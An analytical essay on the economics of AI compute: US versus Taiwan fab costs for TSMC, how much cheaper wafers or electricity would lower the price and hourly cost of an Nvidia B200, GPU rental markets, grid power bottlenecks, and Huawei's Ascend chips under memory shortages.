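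Both can be true, because construction is a small part of a wafer's cost. If the $8.6 billion of non-tool spending in Texas would be $1.9 billion in Taiwan, the difference is $6.7 billion. Spread over twenty years, that is $335 million a year, or 12% of the yearly cost of the tools. If the tools are two thirds of the cost of a wafer, the extra construction cost makes a wafer from Texas about 9% more expensive than one from Taiwan.

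Other estimates range widely, partly because they count different things. *TSMC Arizona Fab Cost Revisited* (Jones, 2021) cites an earlier calculation that differences between the two countries raised a fab's operating cost by 3.4%. TechSpot reported industry estimates that US-made chips would cost up to 30% more.

The best-known comparison with South Korea and China is older. Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association estimated in 2020 that a new fab cost about 30% more over ten years in the United States than in Taiwan or South Korea, and 37% to 50% more than in China. They attributed 40% to 70% of the gap to government incentives. Without those, the gap with Taiwan and South Korea would have been roughly 9% to 18%, which is closer to TechInsights' figure. The association was lobbying for US subsidies at the time, so it had a reason to present the gap as large. The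 Chinese figure is also of little use for leading-edge chips, since Chinese fabs can't buy the most advanced lithography machines.

Japan is harder to compare because TSMC's first fab there makes 28 nm and 16 nm chips, which are many generations old, and its 3 nm fab won't open until 2028.

Some of the American disadvantage comes from delays and distant suppliers. *TSMC Overseas Fabs* (Patel, Lee and Koch, 2025) found that US permits take about twice as long as Taiwanese ones. TSMC is also short of construction workers in Arizona, according to Lee and Blanchard. In Taiwan, it can get almost anything it needs from a supplier within an hour, while the Arizona fab still depends on Asia for many materials. When an outside supplier's gas plant in Arizona failed, impure gas ruined wafers. The fab's quarterly profit fell from $140 million to $1.4 million, though the ruined wafers may not explain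 the whole drop.

Yield doesn't seem to be a lasting problem. By July 2026 the City of Phoenix was reporting that yields at TSMC Arizona matched Taiwan's. In 2024 the head of TSMC Arizona said that its yield was about four percentage points higher than at comparable fabs in Taiwan, but this is weak evidence of which fab is better. Patel and colleagues pointed out that the Arizona fab was mostly making dies of around 100 mm², while Taiwan was making Nvidia's 800 mm² dies. At the defect rate implied by the B200 estimate, a 100 mm² die would have a yield of 94% and an 800 mm² die 60%.

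### What subsidies offset

In 2025 the United States raised its tax credit for investment in chip factories from 25% to 35%, for projects that begin construction by the end of 2026. If all the spending on a fab with the same budget as the Texas one qualified, the credit would be worth $7.9 billion, which is more than the $6.7 billion in extra construction costs. TSMC has also won up to $6.6 billion in federal grants for Arizona, and it is seeking local tax breaks in Texas.

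Other governments also subsidize chip factories. South Korea gives large chipmakers a 20% credit on new facilities, and Japan promised TSMC up to ¥1.2 trillion for its two fabs there. These subsidies influence where companies build, but they lower chip prices only if they also lead companies to build more capacity in total.

### Overseas fabs and TSMC's prices

TSMC expects its overseas fabs to reduce its gross margin by nearly two percentage points in 2026 and by three to four points in the following years, as more US fabs start up, according to 华尔街见闻's *台积电法说会* (2026). It had forecast a reduction of one to two points for 2025, as VectorShift noted.

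If TSMC's margin would otherwise be 68%, losing two points means its costs rise from $32 to $34 for every $100 of sales. TSMC could restore the margin by raising all its prices about 6%, which would add $56 to the cost of a B200.

The two points look small because most of TSMC's production is still in Taiwan. If the overseas fabs bring in 10% of revenue and charge the same prices, they would have to spend $52 for every $100 of sales to bring the whole company's costs to $34. That is 63% more than the Taiwanese fabs spend, far above TechInsights' 10%.

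The two numbers measure different things. TSMC's forecast includes fabs that have begun to depreciate their tools but are not yet full, and it compares them with older fabs that have already written off much of their equipment. TechInsights adjusts for depreciation schedules and compares the same wafer in both places. Each overseas fab should therefore become more profitable as it fills, even while the total effect on TSMC's margin grows as more fabs open.

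TSMC recovers some of the extra cost from customers. Wei said in October that wafer prices depend on the technology and where it is made, according to 三立新聞網's *台積Q3法說／估全年營收成長44% 魏哲家曝晶圓定價*. TSMC doesn't publish the price difference, but even a 30% surcharge for US-made wafers would add only $270 to a B200, which a buyer worried about a war over Taiwan could consider cheap.

TSMC could charge accelerator companies much more than it does. In June its finance chief wouldn't rule out price rises, according to The Next Web's *TSMC does not rule out price rises*, but promised no sudden fourfold or fivefold increases. Wei told investors in July that customers couldn't survive such an increase. Nvidia could survive one, though. If wafers cost five times as much, the logic in a B200 would cost $4,500 instead of $900, and Nvidia would still make a gross profit of $25,000 on the chip. Makers of cheap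 phones would find the increase much harder to absorb.

### What reaches the buyer

A saving at the factory has to get through two companies before it reaches the buyer of an accelerator.

Cheaper factories would first lower TSMC's costs. TSMC's gross margin was 59.5% in the third quarter of 2025. At that margin, a wafer that sells for $17,000 costs about $6,900 to make. If buildings and tools account for 70% of that cost and both became 30% cheaper, TSMC would save $1,450 per wafer, or about $75 per B200. This is much less than the saving from a 30% cut in the wafer price, and TSMC could keep the $75 rather than lower its prices.

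If TSMC cut its wafer price by 30%, Nvidia would save $270 per chip. The share of a cost change that reaches the buyer's price is called pass-through, and it depends on supply and on how buyers respond to prices.

If a bottleneck prevents Nvidia from making more chips, the company has no reason to lower the price, because it already sells every chip it has. The price stays the same and Nvidia keeps the $270.

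**One seller, linear demand.** Suppose Nvidia can make as many chips as it likes and buyers want a − P units at a price of P. With a production cost of c, Nvidia earns (P − c) × (a − P), which is highest at:

P = (a + c) / 2

Half of any change in c reaches the price, so buyers save $135.

**One seller, constant elasticity.** Now suppose that the elasticity of demand, ε, is the same at every price. The Lerner formula can be rearranged to give the price directly:

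P = c × ε / (ε − 1)

The price is a fixed multiple of cost. For a B200 the multiple is about 5.5 ($35,000 divided by $6,400), so cutting the cost by $270 lowers the price by about $1,480.

The two single-seller cases give such different answers because buyers' sensitivity to price changes in only one of them. With linear demand, buyers become less sensitive as the price falls, so the seller keeps part of the saving. With constant elasticity, their sensitivity and the seller's percentage margin both stay the same. Nvidia's accounts can't show which case is closer to the truth, since both are compatible with today's price and cost.

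| Market | Fall in the price of a B200 | Share of its price |
|---|---|---|
| Output limited by a bottleneck | $0 | 0% |
| One seller, linear demand | $135 | 0.4% |
| One seller, constant elasticity | $1,480 | 4.2% |
| Many competing sellers, enough supply | $270 | 0.8% |

In late 2026, the bottleneck case fits best. Nvidia expects supply to limit its sales until at least January 2028.

The fit isn't perfect, because Nvidia seems to charge less than the shortage would allow, and it is raising prices now that memory costs more. It might therefore pass on a saving too. Keeping its margin at 75% would mean cutting the price by $1,080. But Nvidia can justify a price increase by pointing to higher costs, and it has little reason to cut prices while it has more orders than chips. Even if it did, companies that rent accelerators probably wouldn't pay less, because the shortage would keep rents high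 and the chips' owners would keep the difference.

### A cheaper factory or another factory?

The earlier example of an invented product shows why adding capacity matters more for the price than lowering production costs. Factories could make only 20 units, and buyers wanted 100 − P units at a price of P, so the price stayed at 80 even when costs changed. If a new factory adds 10 units at a cost of 40 each, twice the old cost, the price falls to 70 for every buyer.

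The price also depends on who owns the new factory. If the existing seller owns it, the seller will stop at those 10 extra units. Selling more would lower the price of all its units, and the lost revenue would outweigh the gain from the extra sales. Competing companies with the same costs would keep adding capacity until the price fell to 40.

How much extra supply lowers accelerator prices depends on how sensitive buyers are to price. If demand has a constant elasticity of 2, a 10% increase in supply lowers a price of $35,000 by about $1,600. If the elasticity is 4, the price falls by about $800. Even the smaller drop is about three times the $270 buyers would save if they got the full benefit of cheaper wafers. Nvidia already charges less than the shortage allows, so some of the benefit of extra supply would first appear as shorter waiting times and lower rents.

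The new factory has to make the scarce part, though, because extra logic dies are useless without memory and packaging. Memory is the tightest limit, so even very expensive memory capacity would be worth having. Each working B200 uses about 240 GB, including losses. If a new factory's memory cost $30 per gigabyte instead of $15, each extra chip would cost about $10,000 to make instead of $6,400, still far below its price.

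But a memory factory adds to the supply of accelerators only if its owner uses it to make HBM, and in 2026 ordinary memory was also very profitable.

Packaging has been quicker to expand. TSMC's CoWoS capacity grew almost fivefold in two years, yet the company spends only 10% to 20% of its investment budget on packaging, testing and mask making together. That is $6 billion to $13 billion in 2026, compared with $42 billion to $51 billion for advanced logic.

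That expansion didn't make accelerators cheap, because demand grew too. Packaging is still scarce, and Wei said in July that the shortage was holding back TSMC's customers. He welcomed Intel's rival packaging technology, because every package Intel makes would let TSMC sell more wafers.

Logic is becoming scarcer as Rubin and other new chips move to TSMC's 3 nm process. TSMC normally stops adding capacity to a process once it has reached its target, but it has made an exception for 3 nm:

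| New TSMC fab | Process | Planned start of volume production |
|---|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | 3 nm | First half of 2027 |
| Arizona, second fab | 3 nm | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, additional fab | 3 nm | First half of 2028 |
| Japan, second fab | 3 nm | 2028 |
| Texas, proposed | 2 nm or newer | 2031 |

It is also converting tools from its 5 nm lines, which doesn't require a new building, and it expects to more than double its 2 nm capacity in 2027.

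TSMC has reason not to build all the capacity its customers ask for. Wei said that each customer gives an honest forecast but that "all the truth together is not a truth", since they can't all win the sales they predict. TSMC now sends its own staff to check that customers' data centres are being built. Intel made the mistake of building too little. It cancelled fabs in three countries and then ran out of capacity, according to *Intel's fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026).

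### Terafab

The most ambitious plan for new capacity is Terafab, a chip factory in Texas for Tesla and SpaceX. Elon Musk announced it in March 2026, as Carlson and Grush (2026) reported in *Musk says Tesla, SpaceX, xAI chip project to kick off in Texas*. It aims to make enough computing hardware each year to use a terawatt of power. Musk put the whole industry's output at 20 gigawatts, a fiftieth of that, according to Built In's *What Is Elon Musk’s Terafab Project?*.

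The factory would put logic, memory, packaging and testing on one site. The building would cover 100 million square feet, five times the size of the world's largest building, according to *Everything's bigger in Texas* (Hong, 2026). The first phase would cost $16.8 billion and the whole project up to $119 billion, according to *Musks Mega-Fabrik* (News.at, 2026).

The $119 billion budget is far too small for the goal of making a terawatt of accelerators a year. If each accelerator used 1,000 watts, roughly what a B200 uses, that would be a billion accelerators a year. At the B200's die size and yield, making them would take about 4.3 million logic wafers a month and about 85 times the CoWoS capacity that TSMC had at the end of 2025. At the price of TSMC's Texas site, the budget would pay for about five fabs.

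The schedule is tight too. Jon Peddie Research describes small batches from a research fab in late 2026 or early 2027, the first chips from the main site in late 2027, and volume production in 2028. TSMC, with decades of experience, doesn't expect chips from its Texas site until 2031. Wei says that a customer needs about five years to adopt a new process and bring it to high volume.

Intel will license its 14A process to Terafab's owners, which should save them the time of inventing their own. Musk's team will build and run the factory, and has reportedly begun ordering tools from ASML and others (HardverFokusz.hu, *Az Intel és Elon Musk közös Terafabot épít*, 2026). But the licence covers logic chips, not memory, which is the tighter limit.

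TSMC may also use part of the site. Musk denied rumours that it would take over the project but suggested subletting cleanroom space (Shilov, 2026, *Musk rejects rumors of TSMC takeover of Terafab*). Wei confirmed the talks a week later and insisted that TSMC would have to run any fab it used.

Musk's stated reason for building Terafab is supply: "We need the chips, so we’re going to build the Terafab." The saving per chip would be a weak reason, because TSMC's gross profit on the logic dies in a chip like the B200 is only about $530, and Tesla and SpaceX already avoid Nvidia's much larger margin on the chips they design themselves.

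Terafab's chips would leave more accelerators for other buyers if Musk's companies then bought fewer elsewhere, but Musk has said they will keep buying every chip their current suppliers can provide. Until Terafab produces chips in volume, its main effect on other companies may be more competition for the lithography machines and other tools they need for their own fabs.

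## What does an hour of compute cost, and how much would cheap electricity save?

A B200 in a large US data centre costs its owner about $2.04 for every hour of the year. Electricity accounts for 14 cents of that, so free electricity would save about 7%.

A rough calculation gives a similar result. A B200 uses around 1.6 kW, including its share of the cooling and other equipment. Running it all year at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour costs about $1,100. If the hardware costs $50,000 and lasts five years, it costs $10,000 a year before interest.

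### Adding up the cost

The chip alone costs $35,000, the price used so far. SemiAnalysis's lower estimate for a GB200 rack is $3.2 million, or $44,400 per GPU. The extra $9,400 covers ordinary processors, switches and cabling. The owner then has to connect and install the rack. Data Gravity's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* (2026), which draws on purchase orders for the newer GB300 rack, puts its price at about $5 million, or $5.68 million once it is ready to run. Adding that difference, another $9,400 per GPU, to the GB200 price brings the total to $53,800.

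The cost of the building depends on how much power the hardware needs. A Blackwell rack draws at least 132 kW, or 1.83 kW per GPU, and Epoch AI adds 14% for network switches and other machines outside the rack, bringing the total to 2.09 kW per GPU. A hyperscale data centre costs about $12 million per megawatt to build, according to the consultancy CRA's *EFLOPS MWs The economics behind data center growth* (2025), so the building costs about $25,100 per GPU.

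The owner also has to pay interest on this money, or give up the return it could have earned elsewhere. For each dollar invested, the yearly payment that recovers the dollar over n years at an interest rate of r is:

r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Epoch AI's model of a one-gigawatt data centre uses 0.24 for servers and networking and 0.13 for the building. The formula gives those values at an interest rate of about 9%, with hardware that lasts five and a half years and a building that lasts 14. The hardware lifetime is within the range companies use in their accounts. According to Data Gravity, Microsoft, Google and Oracle write off AI servers over four to six years, and CoreWeave over six.

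Epoch AI assumes that the equipment draws 71% of its maximum power on average, and that cooling and power losses add 14%. On those assumptions, each GPU accounts for 1.69 kW, or 14,800 kilowatt-hours a year. Epoch AI uses an electricity price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, an average of state industrial prices weighted by where companies build data centres.

CloudRift's *The True Cost of GPU Ownership* puts staff, insurance and small items at $350 a month for a server with eight GPUs, or about $500 a year per GPU.

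| Item | Calculation | Cost per year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | $35,000 × 0.24 | $8,400 | 47% |
| Rest of the rack, network, installation | $18,800 × 0.24 | $4,500 | 25% |
| Building | $25,100 × 0.13 | $3,300 | 18% |
| Electricity | 14,800 kWh × 8.34 cents | $1,200 | 7% |
| Staff, insurance, small items | $350 × 12 ÷ 8 | $500 | 3% |
| Total | | $17,900 | 100% |

Epoch AI's full model, which also includes taxes, land, water and maintenance, gives $8.5 million a year per megawatt of equipment, or $17,800 a year per GPU at 2.09 kW each. The match is limited evidence for either figure, because the two calculations share their finance and electricity assumptions.

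Smaller owners pay more. CloudRift's itemised costs for an eight-GPU B200 server add up to $2.68 per GPU-hour, 12% of it for electricity. Newer hardware also costs more. The same method gives $2.73 an hour at the $5.68 million that Data Gravity found for a small order of GB300 racks in August 2026. Electricity's share falls to 5%.

A company that rents out its chips can't sell every hour. If it sells 80% of them, it has to charge $2.55 per hour sold to cover the hourly cost of $2.04. If it sells only 60%, it has to charge $3.41.

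### What would change the cost most

| Change | Cost per year | Cost per hour | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $17,900 | $2.04 | |
| Free electricity | $16,700 | $1.91 | −7% |
| Electricity at twice the price | $19,100 | $2.18 | +7% |
| Chip at half the price | $13,700 | $1.56 | −23% |
| Hardware lasts seven years | $15,800 | $1.80 | −12% |
| Hardware lasts three years | $26,500 | $3.03 | +48% |
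| Interest at 12% | $19,500 | $2.23 | +9% |

Raising the interest rate by three percentage points adds more to the cost than doubling the price of electricity does. At 9% interest, financing makes up about $4,600 of the yearly cost, nearly four times as much as electricity. Phillips reported in November 2026 that borrowing costs were rising, which affects neoclouds most because they borrow heavily.

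Useful life is the most uncertain input. A chip may still work in its fifth year, but as Data Gravity points out, its rent falls as better chips appear. If the rent fell by a quarter each year for five years, the owner would have to charge 64% more in the first year to collect the same total as with a constant rent.

Some estimates of the electricity bill are much higher. Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports that Foxconn, which assembles Nvidia's racks, expects a one-gigawatt site with Vera Rubin hardware to cost up to $47 billion and use $1.3 billion of electricity a year. Bernstein also gives $1.3 billion, based on a price of 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*. That is the bill for a full gigawatt running nonstop, but few sites run at full power all year, and the average US industrial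 price was 9.2 cents in June 2026. Even on Foxconn's figures, depreciation is six times the electricity bill.

### If chips sold for what they cost to make

If Nvidia sold the B200 at its production cost of $6,400, the chip would cost $1,500 a year instead of $8,400. The total annual cost would fall from $17,900 to $11,000, or $1.26 an hour, and electricity's share would rise from 7% to 11%. If the rest of the hardware also cost half as much, electricity's share would rise only to 14%, because the owner would still have to pay for the building and the other equipment.

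Cheap power would therefore matter more if chip margins fell. A country that pays 4 cents per kWh for electricity saves $1,200 a year per GPU over one that pays 12 cents, whatever the chip costs. That makes its compute 6% cheaper at today's chip price, and would make it 10% cheaper if chips sold at production cost. Lower margins would improve the position of the Gulf states, or of China with its electricity subsidies, relative to other countries. But the lower chip price would save everyone $6,900 a year per GPU, almost six times as much as free electricity would save now.

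Cheap electricity for chip factories would save even less. Equipment and labour make up at least 70% of a wafer's cost, and electricity is only part of the rest. If a wafer costs TSMC $6,900 to make, the remaining 30% comes to about $108 per B200, roughly what the finished chip's electricity costs in a month.

### Why rents are far above cost

An owner that sells 80% of a B200's hours needs to charge $2.55 an hour, but in early December 2026 the chip rented for $6.62 or $8.92, depending on the index. At $6.62, that owner would take in $46,400 a year. After paying $5,000 a year for the building, electricity and staff, it would earn back the $53,800 cost of the hardware in about 16 months.

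Most customers with longer contracts pay less than these short-term prices. The index provider Silicon Data found that the short-term rent of a B200 rose by 28% between May and November 2026, according to TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*. The price rose by 22% for a 12-month contract and by 14% for a 24-month contract. The smaller increases for longer contracts suggest that customers expect the shortage to ease, since a longer contract covers more of the period when they think compute will be cheaper.

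In the spring, five-year contracts were priced close to cost. *AI Value Capture* (Nishball, Patel and Cheang, 2026) put the price of a GB300 at about $0.70 an hour per petaFLOPS of 8-bit computation, or $3.15 an hour if the chip matches the B200's 4.5 petaFLOPS. It also estimated that a typical project earned its owner 15.6% a year. Applying that return to Data Gravity's $5.68 million rack, with $318,000 a year for space and power, gives a cost of $3.23 an hour. Neoclouds that signed such contracts were therefore earning an ordinary return for a risky business, and their costs already included Nvidia's margin.

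Nishball and colleagues treat cost as the floor for rents on new chips, because nobody will build a data centre that is sure to lose money. The ceiling is the rent at which a customer would do just as well with an older chip. For a Vera Rubin GPU, they estimated a floor of $4.92 an hour and a ceiling of $12.25. At $8, a neocloud would earn 38% a year. Nvidia could take much of that return by charging more for the hardware. They calculated that it could raise its server prices by about 40% and renters would still get cheaper computation than the past trend would give them.

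The floor doesn't apply to chips that companies have already bought. Leaving a chip idle doesn't recover its purchase price, so the owner should accept any rent above the running cost. Running a B200 costs about $1,700 a year, or 19 cents an hour, for electricity, staff and insurance. During a glut, rents could fall a long way towards that amount.

During a shortage, an old chip's rent depends on what customers would pay for the same work on a new one. A B200 rents for $6.62 an hour, or $1.47 per petaFLOPS. An H100 does about 2 petaFLOPS, so it should be worth around $2.90 an hour to a customer who can use either. The transaction index that EconoTimes reported in October stood at $2.74. When B200s become harder to get, some customers turn to H100s, which raises H100 rents even though the chip is four years old. Nishball and colleagues report that prices for one-year H100 contracts rose 40%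 between October 2025 and spring 2026.

The shortage showed signs of easing in late November. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply, and its *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* reported, citing brokers, that some start-ups were quietly trying to sublet servers. SpaceX cut the rent it charged for Blackwell chips from $15.50 an hour to about $11 after Anthropic returned some of them, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. New US limits on renting chips to Chinese users had also put capacity back on the market.

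The rental indexes showed little effect by early December, according to Сизов. Ornn saw short-term rents fall slightly once, when the limits took effect, and Silicon Data found no sign of weaker demand. The head of one neocloud told TechCrunch that about a gigawatt of capacity might return to the market, too little to cause a serious glut. Even SpaceX's reduced rent was above both indexes. However, brokers may notice a change before it appears in an index, and the people who reassured TechCrunch earn their living from the rental market.

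### When there is no power to buy

An owner willing to pay twice as much for electricity may still be unable to get it. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) describes grid connections as a bottleneck that has pushed AI companies to build their own gas-fired power plants. The equipment for these plants is also scarce. Large transformers take two to four years to arrive, and waits for gas turbines have stretched towards seven years, according to Knowledge Problem's *Booming AI Demand Collides With the Grid*. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the think tank CSIS, describes a severe near-term supply crunch.

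Utilities have less reason to hurry than their customers do, which is part of the problem. CRA puts a utility's return on equity at around 10%, much less than a hyperscaler typically earns on its spending.

A data centre also needs a grid connection big enough to meet its peak demand on the hottest afternoon of the year. Epoch AI estimates that a site's peak draw is 2.44 times that of its GPUs alone. Each GPU in a Blackwell rack uses about 1.2 kW, so the site needs 2.9 kW per GPU at peak, compared with an average of 1.7 kW.

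PJM, which runs the grid in much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, holds auctions to pay power plants for being available at such times. The price reached its legal cap of $333 per megawatt per day in consecutive auctions, and PJM still fell 6,623 MW short of its reliability target, according to *Do Data Centers Increase Or Decrease Your Electric Bill?*. At the cap, 2.9 kW of capacity costs about $350 a year, or 2% of the cost of owning a B200. That price barely discourages an AI company, but it is a serious expense for most other electricity users.

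Data centres also raise the price of electricity. Wholesale markets pay every plant the price of the last one needed to meet demand, as Works in Progress explains, so extra demand makes power more expensive for everyone. *Processing Power* (Kay, Reaser and Taylor, 2026) estimates that data centres had raised average US wholesale prices by 2% to 6%, and that prices could rise by as much as 50% by 2028 if companies build all the data centres they have proposed and use them heavily. Prices in PJM's region rose by 76% in the year to early 2026. Ostrovsky notes that an independent monitor attributed up to a quarter of that rise to data centres, while some observers blame PJM's forecasts. If the full price an AI company pays for electricity rose by 50%, a B200 would cost about 3% more to own.

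A B200 that sits in a warehouse for a month waiting for power costs its owner about $1,100 in finance and depreciation, nearly as much as a year's electricity. For the 480,000 or so GPUs in a one-gigawatt site, that is about half a billion dollars a month. The owner also loses about $3,700 per GPU in rent after running costs, assuming a price of $6.62 an hour and 80% of hours sold. That would pay for three years of the GPU's electricity.

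Expensive power can therefore be worth buying if it is available sooner. If an on-site gas plant doubled the cost of electricity for the hardware's whole life, it would add $6,600 per GPU. At $6.62 an hour, the owner would earn that back by starting two months earlier, or about three months earlier at the five-year contract price of $3.15. xAI used gas turbines to open a 140 MW data centre in 122 days. Ostrovsky writes that the turbines reportedly lacked pollution controls, and that nearby levels of nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate lung disease, spiked.

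Data centres could also get connected sooner if they agreed to use less power when the grid is under strain. If they cut their yearly consumption by 0.25% by partly shutting down at peak times, the US grid could take on another 76 GW of demand, according to Ostrovsky. For a B200, that is equivalent to losing 22 hours of work a year, or about $120 in rent. Although the loss is small, the cuts are technically difficult because a large training run needs steady power across thousands of chips at once.

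## Can China get cheaper compute by making its own chips?

Huawei's most advanced AI accelerator, the Ascend 950DT, costs slightly more than an Nvidia B200 and does less than a quarter as much 8-bit computation. Huawei could probably afford to charge much less for it. But a lower price wouldn't give China more of these chips, because the country is short of the memory they need.

### The case for cheap Chinese compute

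About 80% of the price of a B200 is Nvidia's gross profit, so a company that sold near cost could offer cheap computation even with a much weaker chip. Chinese suppliers with government support might do this if Beijing cares more about replacing Nvidia than about Huawei's profits.

On paper, the 950DT is good enough for this to work. Epoch AI gives its speed as 1 petaFLOPS with 8-bit numbers, against 4.5 for a B200, but its memory bandwidth (how fast it reads its memory) is half the B200's. At the memory prices Nvidia paid in 2025, it would cost roughly $5,200 to make (explained below). If Huawei sold it for that, its computation would be a third cheaper than the B200's and its memory bandwidth 70% cheaper. Bandwidth often matters more than computing speed when a chip is generating an answer, because it has to read the model's parameters repeatedly.

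In early 2026, Huawei planned to charge about as much per petaFLOPS as Nvidia. In March, BNN Bloomberg (2026) reported a planned price of about 50,000 yuan for the Ascend 950PR, which has the same logic dies as the 950DT but slower memory. That is $7,500 at September's exchange rate of 6.7 yuan to the dollar. At that price, a petaFLOPS would have cost slightly less than the $7,800 it costs on a B200.

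China also has plenty of electricity. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) suggests that China's huge expansion of its power supply could help it narrow the gap with the United States. *China's Data Center Boom* (China Money Network, 2026) reports a surplus of green power, no public opposition to new sites, and a $560 billion plan to expand the country's information infrastructure.

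Finally, Huawei can make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 chips, compared with 72 in an Nvidia rack, and its next system will link up to 8,192. Many AI models run on a large number of chips at once, so they could work well on such a system if the software keeps the chips from waiting for each other.

### Making the logic dies without the newest machines

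Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's leading foundry, can't buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines. It uses older machines whose light has a longer wavelength and can't print the finest patterns in one exposure. SMIC therefore splits each of these patterns into several simpler ones and prints them one after another. The extra steps take up machine time, raise the cost of each wafer and create more chances for error.

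Even so, SMIC fits only about half as many transistors into each square millimetre as TSMC does with the process Nvidia is using for Rubin. Epoch AI expects that ratio to stay about the same through 2030.

SMIC doesn't publish its yields. As an illustration, Epoch AI assumes that 70% of Huawei's 137 mm² phone chips work. The random-defect model used earlier for the B200 then implies 0.26 defects per square centimetre, four times the rate that gives the B200 a 60% yield. The next table applies that rate to Huawei's accelerators, each of which has two logic dies.

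| Chip | Area of each die | Dies per wafer | Yield | Working pairs per wafer | PetaFLOPS per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C, if SMIC made it | 665 mm² | 80 | 18% | 7 | 5 |
| Ascend 950 | 400 mm² | 143 | 35% | 25 | 25 |
| Nvidia B200, made by TSMC | 800 mm² | 64 | 60% | 19 | 86 |

The table shows why Huawei chose smaller dies for the 950. TSMC made many of the dies for the 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, so low yields at SMIC mattered less for it. In 2024 Huawei used a shell company to get around US export controls and buy about $500 million of wafers from TSMC. SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei got 2.9 million dies this way, which works out at about $170 each.

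SMIC's low yield means it gets far fewer working dies from each wafer, but this doesn't make the logic in a 950 expensive. If SMIC charged $17,000 per wafer, the price used for TSMC's wafers in the B200 estimate, two working dies would cost about $670.

### Memory from three sources

Memory is harder to get. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM shortly before the United States restricted its sale to China in December 2024. Epoch AI expects them to use up these stacks in 2026.

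Chinese chipmakers also buy HBM on the grey market, where it typically costs several times what it does outside China, according to Reuters. The rest has to come from Chinese producers, mainly ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT). TrendForce's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Reportedly Hike Prices on HBM Costs* (2026) says CXMT has begun making HBM3E on a small scale and plans to make much more in 2027.

Huawei hasn't said where it gets the memory for the 950 series. The 950PR probably avoids HBM and uses something closer to the memory in phones, which CXMT can already make in large quantities. This saves scarce HBM for the 950DT, but the 950PR reads its memory at only 1.6 terabytes per second, half the speed of the 910C.

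Huawei doesn't publish its production costs either, so the next table is only a rough guide. It assumes that 80% of packages work and that packaging, board, assembly and testing cost $1,700, as they do for the B200. The grey-market price of $60 per gigabyte is a guess at what "several times" means.

| Chip and memory price | Logic | Memory | Cost of module | Price in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
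| 910C, TSMC dies, memory at $15 per GB | $340 | $1,920 | $4,500 | $16,400 |
| 950DT, memory at $15 per GB | $670 | $2,160 | $5,200 | $37,300 |
| 950DT, memory at $60 per GB | $670 | $8,640 | $13,300 | $37,300 |

If SMIC charged twice as much for wafers, a 950DT would cost only about $840 more to make. The memory price matters far more, and it is the number outsiders know least about. But even with memory at $60 per gigabyte, the chip sells for nearly three times its estimated cost, so Huawei does not seem to be selling near cost.

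### What buyers pay

The September prices come from Reuters, whose sources said Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan for a 950DT. That was 20% to 50% more than two months before, depending on the contract. The 950PR had risen from about 60,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 80,000, and the 910C from 90,000 to more than 110,000.

The March report mentioned a version with faster HBM for about 70,000 yuan. If that was the 950DT, its price more than tripled in six months.

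Reuters's sources blamed the cost of HBM. A 144 GB chip uses about 180 GB once failed packages are included, so the price of memory would have to have risen by $34 to $69 per gigabyte in two months to explain the whole increase. That could happen on a grey market, but it would be a large rise for memory that sold elsewhere for about $15 per gigabyte. Huawei is probably also charging more because its customers have few alternatives. When Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent ordered hundreds of thousands of 950PRs before the launch of DeepSeek's V4 model, the price rose 20% within weeks, according to The Information.

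| Chip | Price | PetaFLOPS (8-bit) | Bandwidth (TB per second) | Price per petaFLOPS | Price per TB per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR, as planned in March | $7,500 | 1 | 1.6 | $7,500 | $4,700 |
| 950PR, September | $11,900 | 1 | 1.6 | $11,900 | $7,500 |
| 910C, September | $16,400 | 0.75 | 3.2 | $21,800 | $5,100 |
| 950DT, September | $37,300 | 1 | 4 | $37,300 | $9,300 |
| Nvidia B200 | $35,000 | 4.5 | 8 | $7,800 | $4,400 |

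The table is a little unfair to the 910C, which has no 8-bit floating-point mode to speed it up. For work that needs 16-bit numbers, the B200 runs at about half its 8-bit speed, and computation costs only 40% more on a 910C than on a B200.

Epoch AI assumed in its comparison that a 950DT would cost $20,000, which would match Nvidia's B300 on bandwidth per dollar. If the 950DT costs $37,300, the B300 provides nearly twice as much bandwidth and about six times as much 4-bit computation per dollar.

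Huawei's large customers may pay less than these quotes. Tom's Hardware reported that Huawei expected $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026. Spread over 1.5 million chips, that is $8,000 each. This is close to the planned price of a 950PR, so the forecast probably didn't include the later price increases.

Chinese companies can't buy B200s instead, because US rules forbid it. Nvidia offered them the RTX 6000D, a weaker chip made for China, at about 50,000 yuan, according to Oninvest's *Huawei has found a way to compete in the AI race*. The full version of that chip, the RTX Pro 6000, has the same 4-bit speed and memory bandwidth as a 950PR. But Chinese companies were slow to order the 6000D because they thought it too expensive for its performance, and in tests it was slower than one of Nvidia's gaming cards. Since then Huawei has raised the price of the 950PR to more than 80,000 yuan and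 still found buyers, which suggests that compute in China has become much scarcer.

### Why selling at cost wouldn't produce more chips

If Huawei cut the price of a 950DT from $37,300 to $13,300, it still wouldn't have more of them to sell. The shortage would keep rental prices high, so buyers would keep the saving, as they would with Nvidia's chips.

If Huawei gave up its margin, it might even produce fewer chips, because it competes with other Chinese chipmakers for grey-market memory and couldn't bid as much.

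Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. The 2026 estimate comes from adding up the memory Huawei can get.

| Chip | Memory | Estimated output in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Non-HBM memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

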